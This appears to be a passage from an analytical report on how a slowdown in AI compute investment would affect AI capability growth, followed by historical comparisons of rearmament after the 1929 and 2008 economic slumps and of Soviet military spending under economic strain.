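Algorithms improve because researchers run experiments, which take compute of their own, *E*. The model uses a standard equation from the economics of ideas:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) *E*^λ

A larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that good ideas become harder to find more quickly. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^λ/*A*^β. If compute for experiments grows steadily, this ratio settles down within months. Were algorithms to improve faster than the steady rate, ideas would become harder to find faster than new experiments could compensate, and progress would slow again. When the ratio is steady, its top and bottom grow equally fast, so λ*g*(*E*) = β*g*(*A*), and therefore:

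*g*(*A*) = (λ/β) × *g*(*E*)

Finally, suppose that labs always divide their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions. Both kinds then grow at the same rate, *g*, and substituting gives:

*g*(*Y*) = *ε*(1 + λ/β) × *g*

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. If λ and β didn't change, *ε* must have been constant too. As long as *ε* stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the horizon's growth rate.

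Suppose the horizon has been doubling every seven months (about 3.3-fold growth a year). At half that growth rate, it would double every 14 months (about 1.8-fold a year). Starting from two-hour tasks today, AI systems would reach 32-hour tasks after 28 months at the faster rate and 56 months at the slower rate. They would reach one-month tasks (about 167 working hours) after 3.7 years or 7.4 years. The delay is greater for harder tasks because reaching them takes more doublings.

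### The test and the 2033 projection

If *ε* is constant, then models with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line when horizon and compute are plotted on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two model families, Llama 3.1 from Meta and Qwen 2.5 from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each family has models of several sizes that its developers trained in nearly the same way.

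A single slope, shared by both families and all the benchmarks, explained 91% of the remaining variation in the 30 data points. Adjusting for models whose developers had used compute inefficiently raised this to 95%. The slope was about 0.45, so a tenfold increase in compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

The fit is good over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, but it tests only part of the argument. Because the algorithms are held fixed, it can't show whether compute drives better algorithms, which account for about half of the horizon's growth in the model. Most of the horizons were also estimated from other benchmarks, and Whitfill and colleagues measured the Llama horizons directly but less carefully than usual.

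The line also showed some sign of levelling off at the top. When *ε* was allowed to fall as compute rises, slower compute growth delayed one-week tasks by seven years instead of two.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending on compute up to 2030 and assumes that chips will keep getting cheaper at the usual rate. On this basis, compute grows at nearly its old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. Systems that complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 under simple extrapolation. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

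The model gives these results if OpenAI's spending goes as the company planned in 2025, with no crash. Some slowing is hard to avoid, because spending cannot keep doubling. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that spending over the whole boom will average only about one and a half times its current share of US output. The damage from a crash should therefore be measured against a boom that is already slowing.

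### Faster than the trend

METR, the research group that measures time horizons, has since found that they are doubling faster than every seven months. It put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at about an hour. At one doubling every seven months, the best models would have reached a little over three hours a year later. In February 2026, METR estimated about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval was wide because METR had too few long tasks to test the model on. By the end of 2026, leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

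This doesn't refute the proportional rule, since labs' compute may also have grown faster than before, but it makes 2033 look late. AI systems need about three and a half doublings to get from 14.5-hour tasks to one-month tasks. Even if the doubling time had lengthened to 14 months immediately after METR's estimate, they would reach one-month tasks in spring 2030, or in autumn 2031 if they started from the bottom of the interval.

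One possible reason for the faster growth is that research depends on staff as well as experiments, which Whitfill and colleagues consider in an appendix. OpenAI's staff had been growing about 1.6-fold a year. If that continued while the growth rate of compute halved, the horizon's growth rate would fall by about 45% instead of 50%, and its doubling time would rise from seven months to about 13 instead of 14. But a company that can't afford chips may well stop hiring, which would bring the doubling time back towards 14 months.

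AI systems that do research could change this far more. Suppose the effective number of researchers, human and AI together, grew fivefold a year. Using the appendix's figures, the doubling time would be only about eight and a half months even if the growth rate of compute halved, so the extra researchers would nearly cancel out the slowdown.

There are two reasons to doubt that they would manage it. First, AI researchers run on chips, so a shortage of compute also limits how many a lab can use. Second, the calculation is based on the assumption that more thinking can substitute for experiments. If researchers already have more good ideas than they can test, adding more researchers mostly increases the number of untested ideas.

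In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the forecasters thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one lab.

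If they are right, the compute model may stop applying within about a year, because it assumes no software-only singularity. It would still be useful for judging what happens if they are wrong, or if automated research needs as many experiments as human research does.

### Why a cut takes time to bite

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, discussed this question with a reader of his writing on AI stocks. The reader thought a crash would slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed internet technologies, because AI progress depends on exponential growth in investment. Less investment would mean weaker AI, which would put off more investors, and so on.

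Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in spending on compute would slow AI a lot, but said that past investment had already "baked in" much of the coming growth, so the effects of a cut might take a couple of years to appear. By then, further advances might have brought investors back. This persuaded the reader that a downward spiral was less likely.

Epoch AI estimates that a lab can rent a small number of chips almost at once, but that buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. It estimates that a data centre costing a few billion dollars takes one to two years to build, a very large one, or a power plant to supply it, two to three years, and a new factory for the most advanced chips four to five. Much of the compute that will come into use in 2027 and 2028 is therefore already on order or under construction.

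The November sell-off shows the same delay. According to Reuters, analysts at UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the American data-centre additions expected in 2028.

However, an order depends on the buyer's ability to pay. On 5 November, the cost of insuring against a default by CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reached a record. If a company like that failed, builders might stop work on its unfinished data centres until a new owner took over. Finished data centres are more likely to keep operating, because their owner, or whoever buys them from a bankrupt owner, is better off running the chips than switching them off as long as customers pay more than the running costs.

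Long lead times also slow the recovery. Suppose a data centre takes two years to build, and companies stop ordering them at the start of 2027 and resume at the start of 2029. New centres keep opening until the end of 2028, then none open until 2031, so the shortage begins just as confidence is returning. It could last longer if chipmakers had cancelled new factories in the meantime.

Lead times can slow growth even without a crash. Epoch AI expects investors to expand in steps, waiting to see what each generation of AI earns before paying for the next. Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the wait. On this reasoning, a single lab would have a trillion dollars' worth of chips in about 2035, rather than in about 2030 as the trend implies. But Elon Musk's xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, so a company or government in a hurry can sometimes build much faster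 than average.

### Three ways it could go

The effect on AI depends on what happens to spending after share prices fall. The table below compares three possibilities with the old trend. Its figures are made up but reasonable, and assume that spending has doubled every year until now, a dollar buys 40% more compute each year, and chips last four years. The best AI system starts with a horizon of eight hours, which grows in proportion to compute and doubles every seven months on the old trend. Year 1 is when the change in spending first reaches working data centres, which may be one to three years after the crash.

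| Spending | Compute growth in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Horizon after year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend: doubles every year | 180% | 180% | 180% | 180% | 927 hours |
| Holds to plan: rises 25% a year | 111% | 91% | 81% | 75% | 151 hours |
| Stays flat | 89% | 64% | 51% | 40% | 69 hours |
| Halves twice, then stays there | 43% | 17% | 13% | −1% | 16 hours |

The top row is only for comparison. If the four big companies doubled their capital expenditure every year for four years, they would be spending almost $12 trillion a year, more than a third of US output.

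**Share prices fall but spending holds.** In 2022, Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value, partly because investors disliked its spending, yet its capital expenditure rose from about $19 billion to $32 billion. Shareholders couldn't stop Mark Zuckerberg because he controlled most of the votes. Todd thought a similar outcome plausible for the large companies because their revenue doesn't depend much on the economy. But he noted that it had become less likely since he first wrote about it, because companies now borrow more and spend a larger share of their revenue. If it did happen, AI would advance about as fast as without the crash, though labs that depend on venture capital might have to merge or sell themselves.

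**If spending stays flat**, compute would still grow for years, because companies would be replacing their small purchases from four years earlier with much larger ones, and each new chip would do more than the one it replaced. Chips might also become cheaper, since Carollo and colleagues find that the boom has driven up the price of components such as memory. After four years, the horizon in the table is 69 hours, or about nine working days. That is less than half the horizon if spending had held to plan, but progress would still be much faster than in an AI winter.

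**Spending falls for several years.** In the table, spending drops to a quarter of its peak, a slightly smaller fall than that of American venture capital after the dot-com crash. Compute keeps growing for three years, then stops growing as the last chips from the boom wear out. The horizon only doubles over four years. Spending would fall this far only if the profitable companies cut deeply as well as the indebted ones, perhaps because customers had stopped paying for AI or lenders were demanding their money back. A government could limit the fall, for instance with defence contracts.

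The table counts all compute, while the model depends on the compute that labs use for research and training. A lab could therefore reduce the slowdown by moving chips from serving customers to research. But a lab short of money would be tempted to do the opposite, because customers bring in cash.

How far a crash would slow progress depends heavily on when it happens. If companies cut their orders in early 2027, most of the reduction in compute would be felt from 2028 or 2029 onwards. By then, if the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is right, AI would already have taken over much of AI research. The crash would come too late to prevent that, although the automated researchers would have fewer chips to run on and to use for experiments.

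## Rearmament and war after the slumps of 1929 and 2008

Military spending rose sharply in the decade after the Wall Street crash of 1929, and the decade ended in a world war. After the financial crisis of 2008, many governments cut their armed forces, and the great powers did not fight each other. The 2008 crisis began at least as badly as the 1929 one, so the size of the initial shock cannot explain the difference.

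### Four countries in the 1930s

The table gives each country's output as a percentage of its 1929 level, followed by its military burden.

| Year | Germany: output | Burden | Japan: output | Burden | Britain: output | Burden | US: output | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 100 | 1.0% | 100 | 4.5% | 100 | 2.4% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 1930 | 99 | 1.0% | 93 | 4.4% | 99 | 2.4% | 91 | 1.1% |
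| 1931 | 91 | 1.2% | 94 | 5.0% | 94 | 2.5% | 84 | 1.1% |
| 1932 | 84 | 1.5% | 102 | 6.1% | 95 | 2.4% | 73 | 1.3% |
| 1933 | 90 | 3.2% | 112 | 6.4% | 98 | 2.5% | 71 | 1.3% |
| 1934 | 98 | 3.4% | 112 | 6.1% | 104 | 2.5% | 77 | 1.0% |
| 1935 | 105 | 5.5% | 115 | 6.1% | 108 | 2.9% | 83 | 1.2% |
| 1936 | 114 | 7.6% | 123 | 6.2% | 113 | 3.8% | 95 | 1.3% |
| 1937 | 121 | 9.6% | 129 | 10.0% | 117 | 5.0% | 99 | 1.2% |
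| 1938 | 131 | 18.1% | 138 | 14.3% | 118 | 6.9% | 95 | 1.3% |

The output figures are estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison. The German burdens come from *Entwicklung der Militärausgaben in Deutschland von 1925 bis 1944* (2017), a paper by the German parliament's research service. The Japanese and American burdens are based on spending and output figures in O'Neil's *Interwar U.S. and Japanese National Product and Defense Expenditure* (2003). The British burdens are approximate. They cover financial years starting in April and are based on army, navy and air force budgets collected by Statista, plus the money the government borrowed for arms from 1937.

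The countries with the deepest slumps were not always the ones that armed most. The United States lost the most output, 29% by 1933, and armed the least. Its military burden, or military spending as a share of output, rose by half between 1929 and 1932, but mainly because output shrank, as spending after inflation grew by only 14%. Japan had a mild slump, and in the estimates O'Neil prefers its output never fell below the 1929 level, yet it carried the heaviest burden of the four until Germany overtook it in 1936. Only Germany had both a deep slump and an enormous build-up.

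Even in Germany, the build-up came after output hit bottom in 1932, when the military burden was still 1.5%. Britain cut its military budgets from £113 million in 1929–30 to £103 million in 1932–33, and began to raise them quickly only in 1935, when output was already 8% above its 1929 level. If the Depression caused these build-ups, it did so after a delay.

The German figures are uncertain because the Nazi government hid much of its spending. It paid arms makers with "Mefo bills", which were promises of later payment. Banks held these bills as assets, and the military budget did not include them. A student journal, *Populo Spring 2019* (2019), gives higher burdens of 6% for 1934 and 13% for 1936. The two sets of figures are close for 1933, before the bills circulated widely, and for 1938, so the hidden spending probably explains most of the gap.

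### Extremists in power

The Depression's strongest link to rearmament is that it helped Adolf Hitler win power. The Nazi party took 2.6% of the vote in 1928 and 37% in July 1932. Between those elections, German national income fell by about 25% after inflation, and a banking crisis in 1931 froze credit (Chambon, 2026, *Bombers and Bread*). The Nazis campaigned on "labour and bread". In February 1933, days after becoming chancellor, Hitler told his ministers that the next five years must go to rearmament and that they should judge every job scheme by whether it helped. Large-scale spending on rearmament came later, so the timing is consistent with this link.

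A more moderate government would probably have rearmed too. Most German parties wanted to undo the Treaty of Versailles, which had limited the army to 100,000 men, and the army had been secretly planning to expand since the 1920s. But a moderate government would have been much less likely to try to conquer eastern Europe. A slump was also not enough by itself to bring extremists to power, since American voters went through a worse one and elected Franklin Roosevelt.

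Japanese army officers began to expand the empire without waiting for voters or ministers. In September 1931 they started seizing Manchuria, a Chinese region where Japan already had troops and business interests. Hard times may have won them support. Japan had returned to fixing its currency to gold in January 1930, just as its main export market was collapsing. Many farming families depended on silk, and the price of raw silk in New York fell from nearly $5 a pound in 1929 to about $1.25 in 1932. But the ambition to expand was older than the slump. Officers in Manchuria had assassinated the local warlord in June 1928, more than a year before the crash.

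The fate of Korekiyo Takahashi, who became Japan's finance minister in December 1931, suggests that the economy soon stopped mattering to rearmament. He took Japan off the gold standard and funded more spending by having the central bank buy government bonds, and Japan recovered early. According to the historical archive JACAR, he had expected to balance the budget once tax receipts recovered, but military spending kept rising. When he tried to restrain it, army officers killed him. Japan's military burden stayed near 6% from 1932 to 1936, then jumped when full-scale war with China began. The historian Akira Hara, cited in *Total War from the Economic Perspective*, likewise regards the Japanese economy as basically a peacetime one until 1937.

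### Trade and jobs

Governments reacted to the Depression by shutting out each other's goods. The United States raised its tariffs in 1930, and in 1932 Britain began to favour trade within its empire. Germany and Japan relied on imported raw materials, so politicians who wanted to take territory could argue that their countries could no longer depend on foreign markets. The officers who seized Manchuria had convinced themselves that its resources were essential to Japan's prosperity.

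Rearmament also worsened the shortage of imports. Arms factories use foreign ore and rubber but make little that a country can export in peacetime to pay for them. *Populo* argues that Germany could have afforded both its imports and its arms if it had rearmed more slowly. The government had therefore helped create the shortage of raw materials that a German planner in 1938 might have cited as a reason to conquer territory.

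Arms orders created jobs, though economists disagree about how many. Chambon found a secret list of firms that supplied the German air force. In 1933 these firms had 30 plants in 18 of the country's 358 employment districts. Comparing those districts with the rest from 1932 to 1936, Chambon estimates that military orders explain about 32% of the national fall in unemployment. Earlier trends did not differ between the two groups, and districts neighbouring the 18 seem to have gained jobs too.

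The size of the effect is doubtful, however. Chambon's simplest method puts the extra fall in unemployment in a supplier district at 1.8% of the population, and the preferred method puts it at about 6%. The larger figure is hard to reconcile with Chambon's own chart, in which the unemployed initially make up less than 6% of the population in those districts. Comparing districts also cannot measure what the whole country lost when the government held down consumption to free resources for arms.

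*Deficit spending in the Nazi recovery, 1933–1938* (Ritschl, 2002) concludes that government deficits played only a minor part in the German recovery. *Military Keynesianism* (Harrison, 2019) adds that output began to recover in 1932, before Hitler took power, and that the stimulus from deficits was modest until 1937. For Britain, *Rearmament to the Rescue?* (Crafts and Mills, 2013) estimates that each extra £100 of government spending raised output by only £30 to £80.

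Whichever estimate is right, Germany probably did not rearm mainly to create jobs. Building roads and houses would also have put people to work, but by 1934 Germany was spending more on arms than on civilian job creation. A government arming to create jobs would have slowed down once the country reached full employment, as Germany did in about 1936, but Germany's military burden more than doubled over the next two years.

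Britain and the United States did not use arms to end the slump either. Harrison notes that American defence spending first passed 2% of output in 1940. British politicians resisted rearming for years. At the Labour Party's 1936 conference, Hugh Dalton wanted to press ahead, but the party's leader, Clement Attlee, feared that militarism could bring fascism to Britain, according to Chatham House's *What Britain can learn from its struggle to rearm in the 1930s* (2026). British strategists also had a reason not to overspend. Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence* explains that they regarded a strong economy as the "fourth arm of defence" because they expected to win a long war if they could avoid losing a short one. Fear of Germany eventually outweighed these objections, and spending on the armed services more than tripled between 1934–35 and 1938–39.

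*Military Expenditures and Economic Growth* (Castillo, Lowell and colleagues, 2001) also found fear to be the most common motive for military spending, in a longer comparison covering France, Germany, Japan, Russia and the United States from 1870 to 1939. It found no general link between military spending and either output or its growth, even after allowing for delays of several years. The best predictor of a country's spending was its spending the year before. The researchers judged that fear of other states drove spending in 12 of 15 episodes, one for each country in each of three periods. Governments seeking support at home were important in only two, including Japan between the wars.

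### What happened after 2008

*The Irony of Global Economic Governance* (Drezner, 2012) compares the first four years of the two slumps. Nine months into the 2008 crisis, world industrial output had fallen further than at the same stage of the Depression, and trade had fallen more than twice as far, but after that the two slumps diverged.

| Four years after the crisis began | After 1929 | After 2008 |
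|---|---|---|
| World industrial output | About a third lower | 10% higher |
| World trade | 25% lower | More than 5% higher |

In November 2008 the G20, a group of large economies, promised to avoid protectionism, but within six months 17 of its 20 members had broken the promise. Even so, the barriers that governments put up in the twelve months after the crisis peaked touched under 0.8% of world trade, and those of 2010 only 0.2%. Public support for trade also rose. In 24 countries surveyed both before and after the crisis, it averaged 78.5% in 2007 and 83.6% in 2012.

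Central banks cut interest rates together and lent to each other. In October 2008, the main rich countries agreed to unlimited currency swaps, in which one central bank lends its currency to another and receives the other's currency in exchange. A European bank that had to repay a loan in dollars could then borrow dollars from its central bank instead of selling assets at any price. The United States made similar arrangements with Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea. In 2009 the G20 agreed to triple the resources of the International Monetary Fund to $750 billion.

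Drezner finds that the 2008 crisis caused neither the arms races nor the wars of distraction that many analysts had expected. The Institute for Economics and Peace, which ranks countries by peacefulness, found the world about as peaceful in 2012 as in 2007. Violence between states had declined, and so had military spending in most of the countries it covered. Drezner himself had feared another depression, and a review of his later book in Boston Review agrees that the world avoided one.

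Drezner could judge only the first four years after the 2008 crash, whereas war came to Europe ten years after the 1929 crash. He wrote before Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and the United States imposed tariffs on China in 2018. Still, nothing had happened by 2012 comparable to the four years after 1929, when Japan conquered Manchuria, Hitler came to power, and Germany's military burden tripled.

### American cuts and Chinese growth

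In August 2011, during a weak recovery, the US Congress capped spending for ten years to reduce borrowing, as part of a deal to raise the government's debt limit. American spending on national defence fell from about $706 billion in 2011 to $590 billion in 2015. Much of this would have happened anyway, because funding for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan fell by nearly $100 billion a year as troops came home, but the caps also squeezed the ordinary defence budget. European governments made similar choices. British defence spending fell from 2.42% of output in 2010 to 2.02% in 2015, according to ICAEW's *Chart of the week* (2026), and Germany's fell from 1.4% to 1.2%.

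China's official defence budget grew by 10% to 13% in each of those years. Its economy grew about as fast before adjusting for inflation, so military spending stayed a little under 2% of GDP. China could therefore buy far more weapons without lowering its people's living standards.

American and Chinese military budgets moved in opposite directions, which is not what one expects in an arms race. They seem to have depended more on each country's finances than on the other's weapons. However, countries can be rivals even when their total budgets don't show it. In 2011 the United States announced that it would shift its military attention towards Asia, which it could do while spending less overall.

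### Do hard times or good times cause wars?

The theory of **diversionary war** holds that leaders start conflicts to distract people from hardship. The usual example is Argentina, whose military government invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 while facing a recession and inflation of over 100%. Crowds who had been protesting came out to cheer. If the theory is right, leaders should be more aggressive in downturns, especially when they are in danger of losing power. But other countries can see this danger and may avoid giving a struggling leader a pretext.

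The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that prosperity is more dangerous than a slump, because it fills the treasury and makes leaders confident of winning, while a slump makes them cautious. On this view, wars should start during or after a recovery.

Dale Copeland, a political scientist, thinks that expectations about trade matter more than current prosperity in whether a country goes to war. Suppose a country gains 100 from trade if its partners keep trading, loses 50 if they cut it off, and expects to gain 20 from seizing what it needs by force. If it thinks trade has a 90% chance of continuing, peace is worth 85. At 40%, peace is worth only 10, less than war. The country becomes willing to fight once the chance falls below about 47%, even if trade is still flowing. Copeland's theory fits Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, a few months after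 the United States, which had supplied most of Japan's oil, stopped selling it any. It explains less well how the conflict began, because the Americans cut off the oil in response to Japanese conquests.

Statistical studies give little support to the idea of diversionary war. Brett Ashley Leeds and David Davis (1997) examined 18 industrial democracies from 1952 to 1988 and found no consistent link between economic trouble and aggression abroad. Because they studied only democracies, their result is weak evidence about dictatorships such as Argentina's.

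The evidence fits Blainey's view better. In *Economic Growth and Violent International Conflict*, Boehmer (2010) found that economic growth raised the risk of violent conflict between states in a worldwide sample from 1875 to 1999, but growth in military spending did not. Boehmer argues that several good years make leaders more willing to answer a threat with force and to escalate. In *Economic Growth's Catalyzing Effect on War*, Boehmer and Sacko (2023) add that trade and democratic neighbours make this less likely.

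Other studies support the part of Copeland's argument that links trade to peace, though they measure actual trade rather than the trade leaders expect. *How the Wealth of Nations Conditions the Liberal Peace* (Mousseau, Hegre and Oneal, 2003) found substantially fewer fatal disputes between 1885 and 1992 where trade was economically important. *Investing in the Peace* (Gartzke, Li and Boehmer) argues that foreign investment and monetary cooperation can also affect whether states fight, which would give the currency swaps of 2008 some political importance.

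Boehmer's result counts against Christiano's argument, in the 2013 debate, that faster growth means fewer wars before advanced AI arrives. In the earlier example, growth brought AI forward by five years. The resulting reduction in the total risk of war before AI arrives would disappear if growth also raised the yearly risk from 1% to just over 1.1%.

The 1930s fit Blainey's theory better than one might expect. Japan began full-scale war with China when its output was 29% above the 1929 level, and Germany invaded Poland after seven years of growth. Only Japan's seizure of Manchuria took place near the bottom of the slump. So the Depression may have helped put aggressive leaders in power, and the recovery then paid for their armies. A study that compares each war with growth in the few years before it would count the war of 1939 as one that followed good times and miss the slump.

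### Why the two slumps ended differently

The most obvious difference is that the second slump was much shorter. In the early 1930s, countries that kept their currencies fixed to gold could not easily cut interest rates or rescue their banks, and those that let their currencies fall recovered sooner. Central banks in 2008 had no such limit. *The System Worked* (2013), Drezner's later article, gives much of the credit for the shorter slump to international cooperation. Trade also recovered, so no large country had reason to think it needed to conquer territory to get raw materials.

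Nuclear weapons could explain why the great powers did not fight each other after 2008, even if the economy had no effect. Nobody had them in the 1930s, but by 2008 the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all did, which made a war between any of them potentially suicidal. Nuclear weapons do not explain why so many governments cut their military budgets.

The type of government may also matter. Tooze's *How do we avoid the pitfalls of appeasement?* describes Nazi Germany, fascist Italy, imperial Japan and the Soviet Union as states that saw politics as total mobilisation, while the liberal powers wanted security at an affordable price. The 2008 crisis hit hardest in the United States and Europe, where most governments were established democracies allied with each other.

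Two cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most, because they all changed together. If trade policy, central banks, nuclear weapons and type of government can each be either favourable or unfavourable to peace, there are 16 possible combinations, and the two slumps are examples of only two. The factors also affect each other. Central banks that stop a slump early protect trade and leave extremists with fewer votes, so a historian could credit the central banks, the trade or the weakness of the extremists.

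In the 1930s, Britain and the United States restricted trade and had no nuclear weapons, and the United States had a deeper slump than Germany, yet neither set out to conquer its neighbours. So a country could stay peaceful without nuclear weapons or open trade, although Germany and Japan might have needed both to do so.

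## Economic strain and arms spending in the Soviet Union and Russia

The Soviet Union began to cut its armed forces in 1988 as its public finances collapsed. Russia, under heavy sanctions for invading Ukraine, nearly doubled its military spending as a share of GDP between 2021 and 2024. Two equations devised by Lewis Fry Richardson help explain how economic strain could contribute to either result.

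### Richardson's arms-race model

Richardson was a British physicist and a Quaker, known for his work on the mathematics of weather. He began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. His model follows the arms of two rival countries, A and B:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *x* is A's level of arms, *y* is B's, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those levels change. The term *ky* is A's reaction to B's arms, so a more fearful country has a larger *k*. The term *ax* is the restraint imposed by cost, which grows as A accumulates arms. The constant *g* is A's grievance, meaning hostility or ambition that would lead it to arm even if B had no weapons. It is negative if A is content. The letters *l*, *b* and *h* are the corresponding constants for B.

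If both countries scrapped all their weapons but kept their grievances, A would start to rearm at speed *g* and B at speed *h*. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* gives the levels at which neither side has any reason to change:

*x* = (*bg* + *kh*) / (*ab* − *kl*)

*y* = (*lg* + *ah*) / (*ab* − *kl*)

The two countries move towards these levels only if *ab* is greater than *kl*, meaning that cost restrains them more than fear drives them to arm. If *kl* is greater, the balance is unstable, and the two sides can go on arming without limit. Richardson thought such a race could lead to war. The economist Ron Smith (2020) notes in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that it could in principle lead to bankruptcy instead.

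Suppose that *a* and *b* are 1, *k* and *l* are 0.8, and *g* and *h* are 1. Both countries' arms settle at 5. At that level, fear adds 4 a year to each side's arms, grievance adds 1, and cost takes away 5.

Now A's economy gets into trouble, and *a* rises to 1.25. The cost term now subtracts 6.25 a year, so A begins to disarm. B's equation hasn't changed, but B has less to fear as A's arms shrink, so it disarms too. A ends at about 2.95 and B at about 3.36.

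But hardship might also make A more hostile, perhaps because its leaders blame B for it. If *g* also rises to 3, A ends at about 6.2 and B at about 6.0, so both are more heavily armed than before the hardship. The two effects cancel when *g* is 2.25. Whether strain leads to more arms or fewer therefore depends on which term it changes and by how much.

The model is better for organising an argument than for making predictions. Richardson tested it on the combined military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The yearly increases fitted his line almost perfectly, but there were only four of them. Budgets would also have grown this way if each country's generals and arms makers had been pushing for more money regardless of what other countries spent. As Smith points out, *a* could measure bureaucratic inertia as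 easily as cost, and later studies have found little evidence of stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan fitted the pattern fairly well from 1962 to 1997, but stopped at about the time both became openly nuclear powers.

### How strained was the Soviet economy?

Apart from the war years, the Soviet economy grew quickly from the 1920s to the 1960s. Growth then slowed, and the slowdown worsened sharply in the mid-1970s. *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2000) compares official Soviet figures with estimates by the CIA and by the Russian economist G. I. Khanin. The three sets of figures differ on how much the country produced, but all show growth declining. In the decade before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet economy, even on the CIA's figures, which probably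 overstated Soviet performance.

The Soviet Union was also trying to match a much richer rival. The CIA estimated that Soviet output peaked at 57% of America's in 1970. If the United States spends 6% of its output on arms, a country with half the output has to spend 12% to keep up, and it may also have to subsidize its allies.

Most estimates put Soviet military spending in the early 1980s at 15% to 20% of output, compared with 5% to 6% in the United States. The CIA estimated about 15% for 1980, and the economist Clifford Gaddy reached 20% by counting the share of the workforce employed in defence. The Soviet government kept its real military budget secret and set prices itself, so researchers have to estimate the burden. Misjudging the size of the economy also changes the estimated share. For example, military spending of 60 is 15% of an output of 400, but 20% of an output of 300.

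*Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (2018) examines scholars' long-standing charge that Western economists and the CIA failed to notice that the Soviet economy was heading for collapse. The CIA seems to have overstated the level of Soviet output, but it did record the slowdown, which mattered more for how long the Soviet Union could keep competing.

The Soviet Union had fallen furthest behind in computing. In 1987 it made 51,000 personal computers, while the United States made almost 8.7 million. Soviet generals were fairly confident in their existing weapons but feared the next American generation, which would rely on microelectronics. Strategic Computing was one of the American programmes then under way. Some Soviet generals wanted a crash programme in electronics as large as the one that had produced their country's nuclear missiles. But the Soviet Union had built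 those missiles in the 1950s, when its economy was growing fastest. According to Gorbachev, the armed forces were already taking 20 billion of the 25 billion roubles the country spent on science.

Spending more at home might not have been enough. Western companies were increasingly sharing the cost of new technology through alliances and foreign factories, and Western export restrictions helped keep the Soviet Union out of these arrangements. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that this gave even conservative officials a reason to want better relations with the West.

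### Why restraint came so late

The Soviet Union had carried a heavy military burden for decades, but while its economy grew quickly, it could still raise living standards. Suppose a country spends 15% of its output on arms and increases that spending by 4% a year. If output grows by 5%, everything else can grow by about 5% too. If output grows by 1%, arms take more than half of the increase, and everything else grows by only 0.5%. If output doesn't grow, the rest of the economy has to shrink. In Richardson's terms, *a* rose as growth slowed, even though the burden had changed much less.

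Soviet leaders also needed several bad years to be sure they were seeing a trend. Records of Politburo meetings from 1980 onwards show much worry about decline. Leonid Brezhnev and his two successors limited the growth of military spending, and in 1980–81 the leadership privately ruled out sending troops into Poland.

Gorbachev at first increased military spending under his five-year plan for 1986–90, and he escalated the war in Afghanistan in the hope of ending it. He expected faster growth to pay for all this, but figures collected by Brooks and Wohlforth show that it didn't.

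| | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 4.1% | 1.3% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| Budget deficit, share of output | 2.4% | 6.2% | 8.8% | 11% |
| Internal government debt, share of output | 20% | 22% | 36% | 43% |

The growth of 1986 came from a good harvest. Gorbachev made large military cuts only after the plan had clearly failed. In December 1988 he announced that the armed forces would shrink by half a million people, without asking for anything in return. The Politburo discussed publishing the true military burden to win support at home, but Gorbachev refused because the cuts would have looked absurdly small in comparison.

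A year earlier, in December 1987, Gorbachev and Reagan had signed the main arms agreement, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, told the American secretary of state that his country had accepted such a lopsided deal because it was in trouble.

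### Competing explanations of the Cold War's end

Brooks and Wohlforth conclude that economic decline was the main cause of the reversal in Soviet foreign policy, and that the new ideas of the period were largely a response to that decline. They test this by looking at officials who disliked those ideas. Many conservative generals, arms-industry managers and party officials accepted that the country had to spend less on its rivalry with the West, which they should not have done if ideas had been the main cause. Dmitry Yazov, later Gorbachev's defence minister, recalled thinking in 1985 that there was nothing left to invest in the economy.

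The test is good, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Yazov gave that interview in 1998, knowing that the Soviet Union had collapsed. Opposing a general secretary was also risky, so an official's silence in 1988 doesn't prove he agreed.

Other historians think Gorbachev had a real choice. According to *Baltic Worlds*, the economy was stagnating in 1985 but not in crisis, and his colleagues did not choose him as a reformer. English (2002), in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, argues that Brooks and Wohlforth give too little weight to Gorbachev and the "new thinkers" around him. A different leader might have held on to the empire, let living standards fall and arrested anyone who complained. North Korea did much the same in the 1990s, continuing its nuclear programme through a famine.

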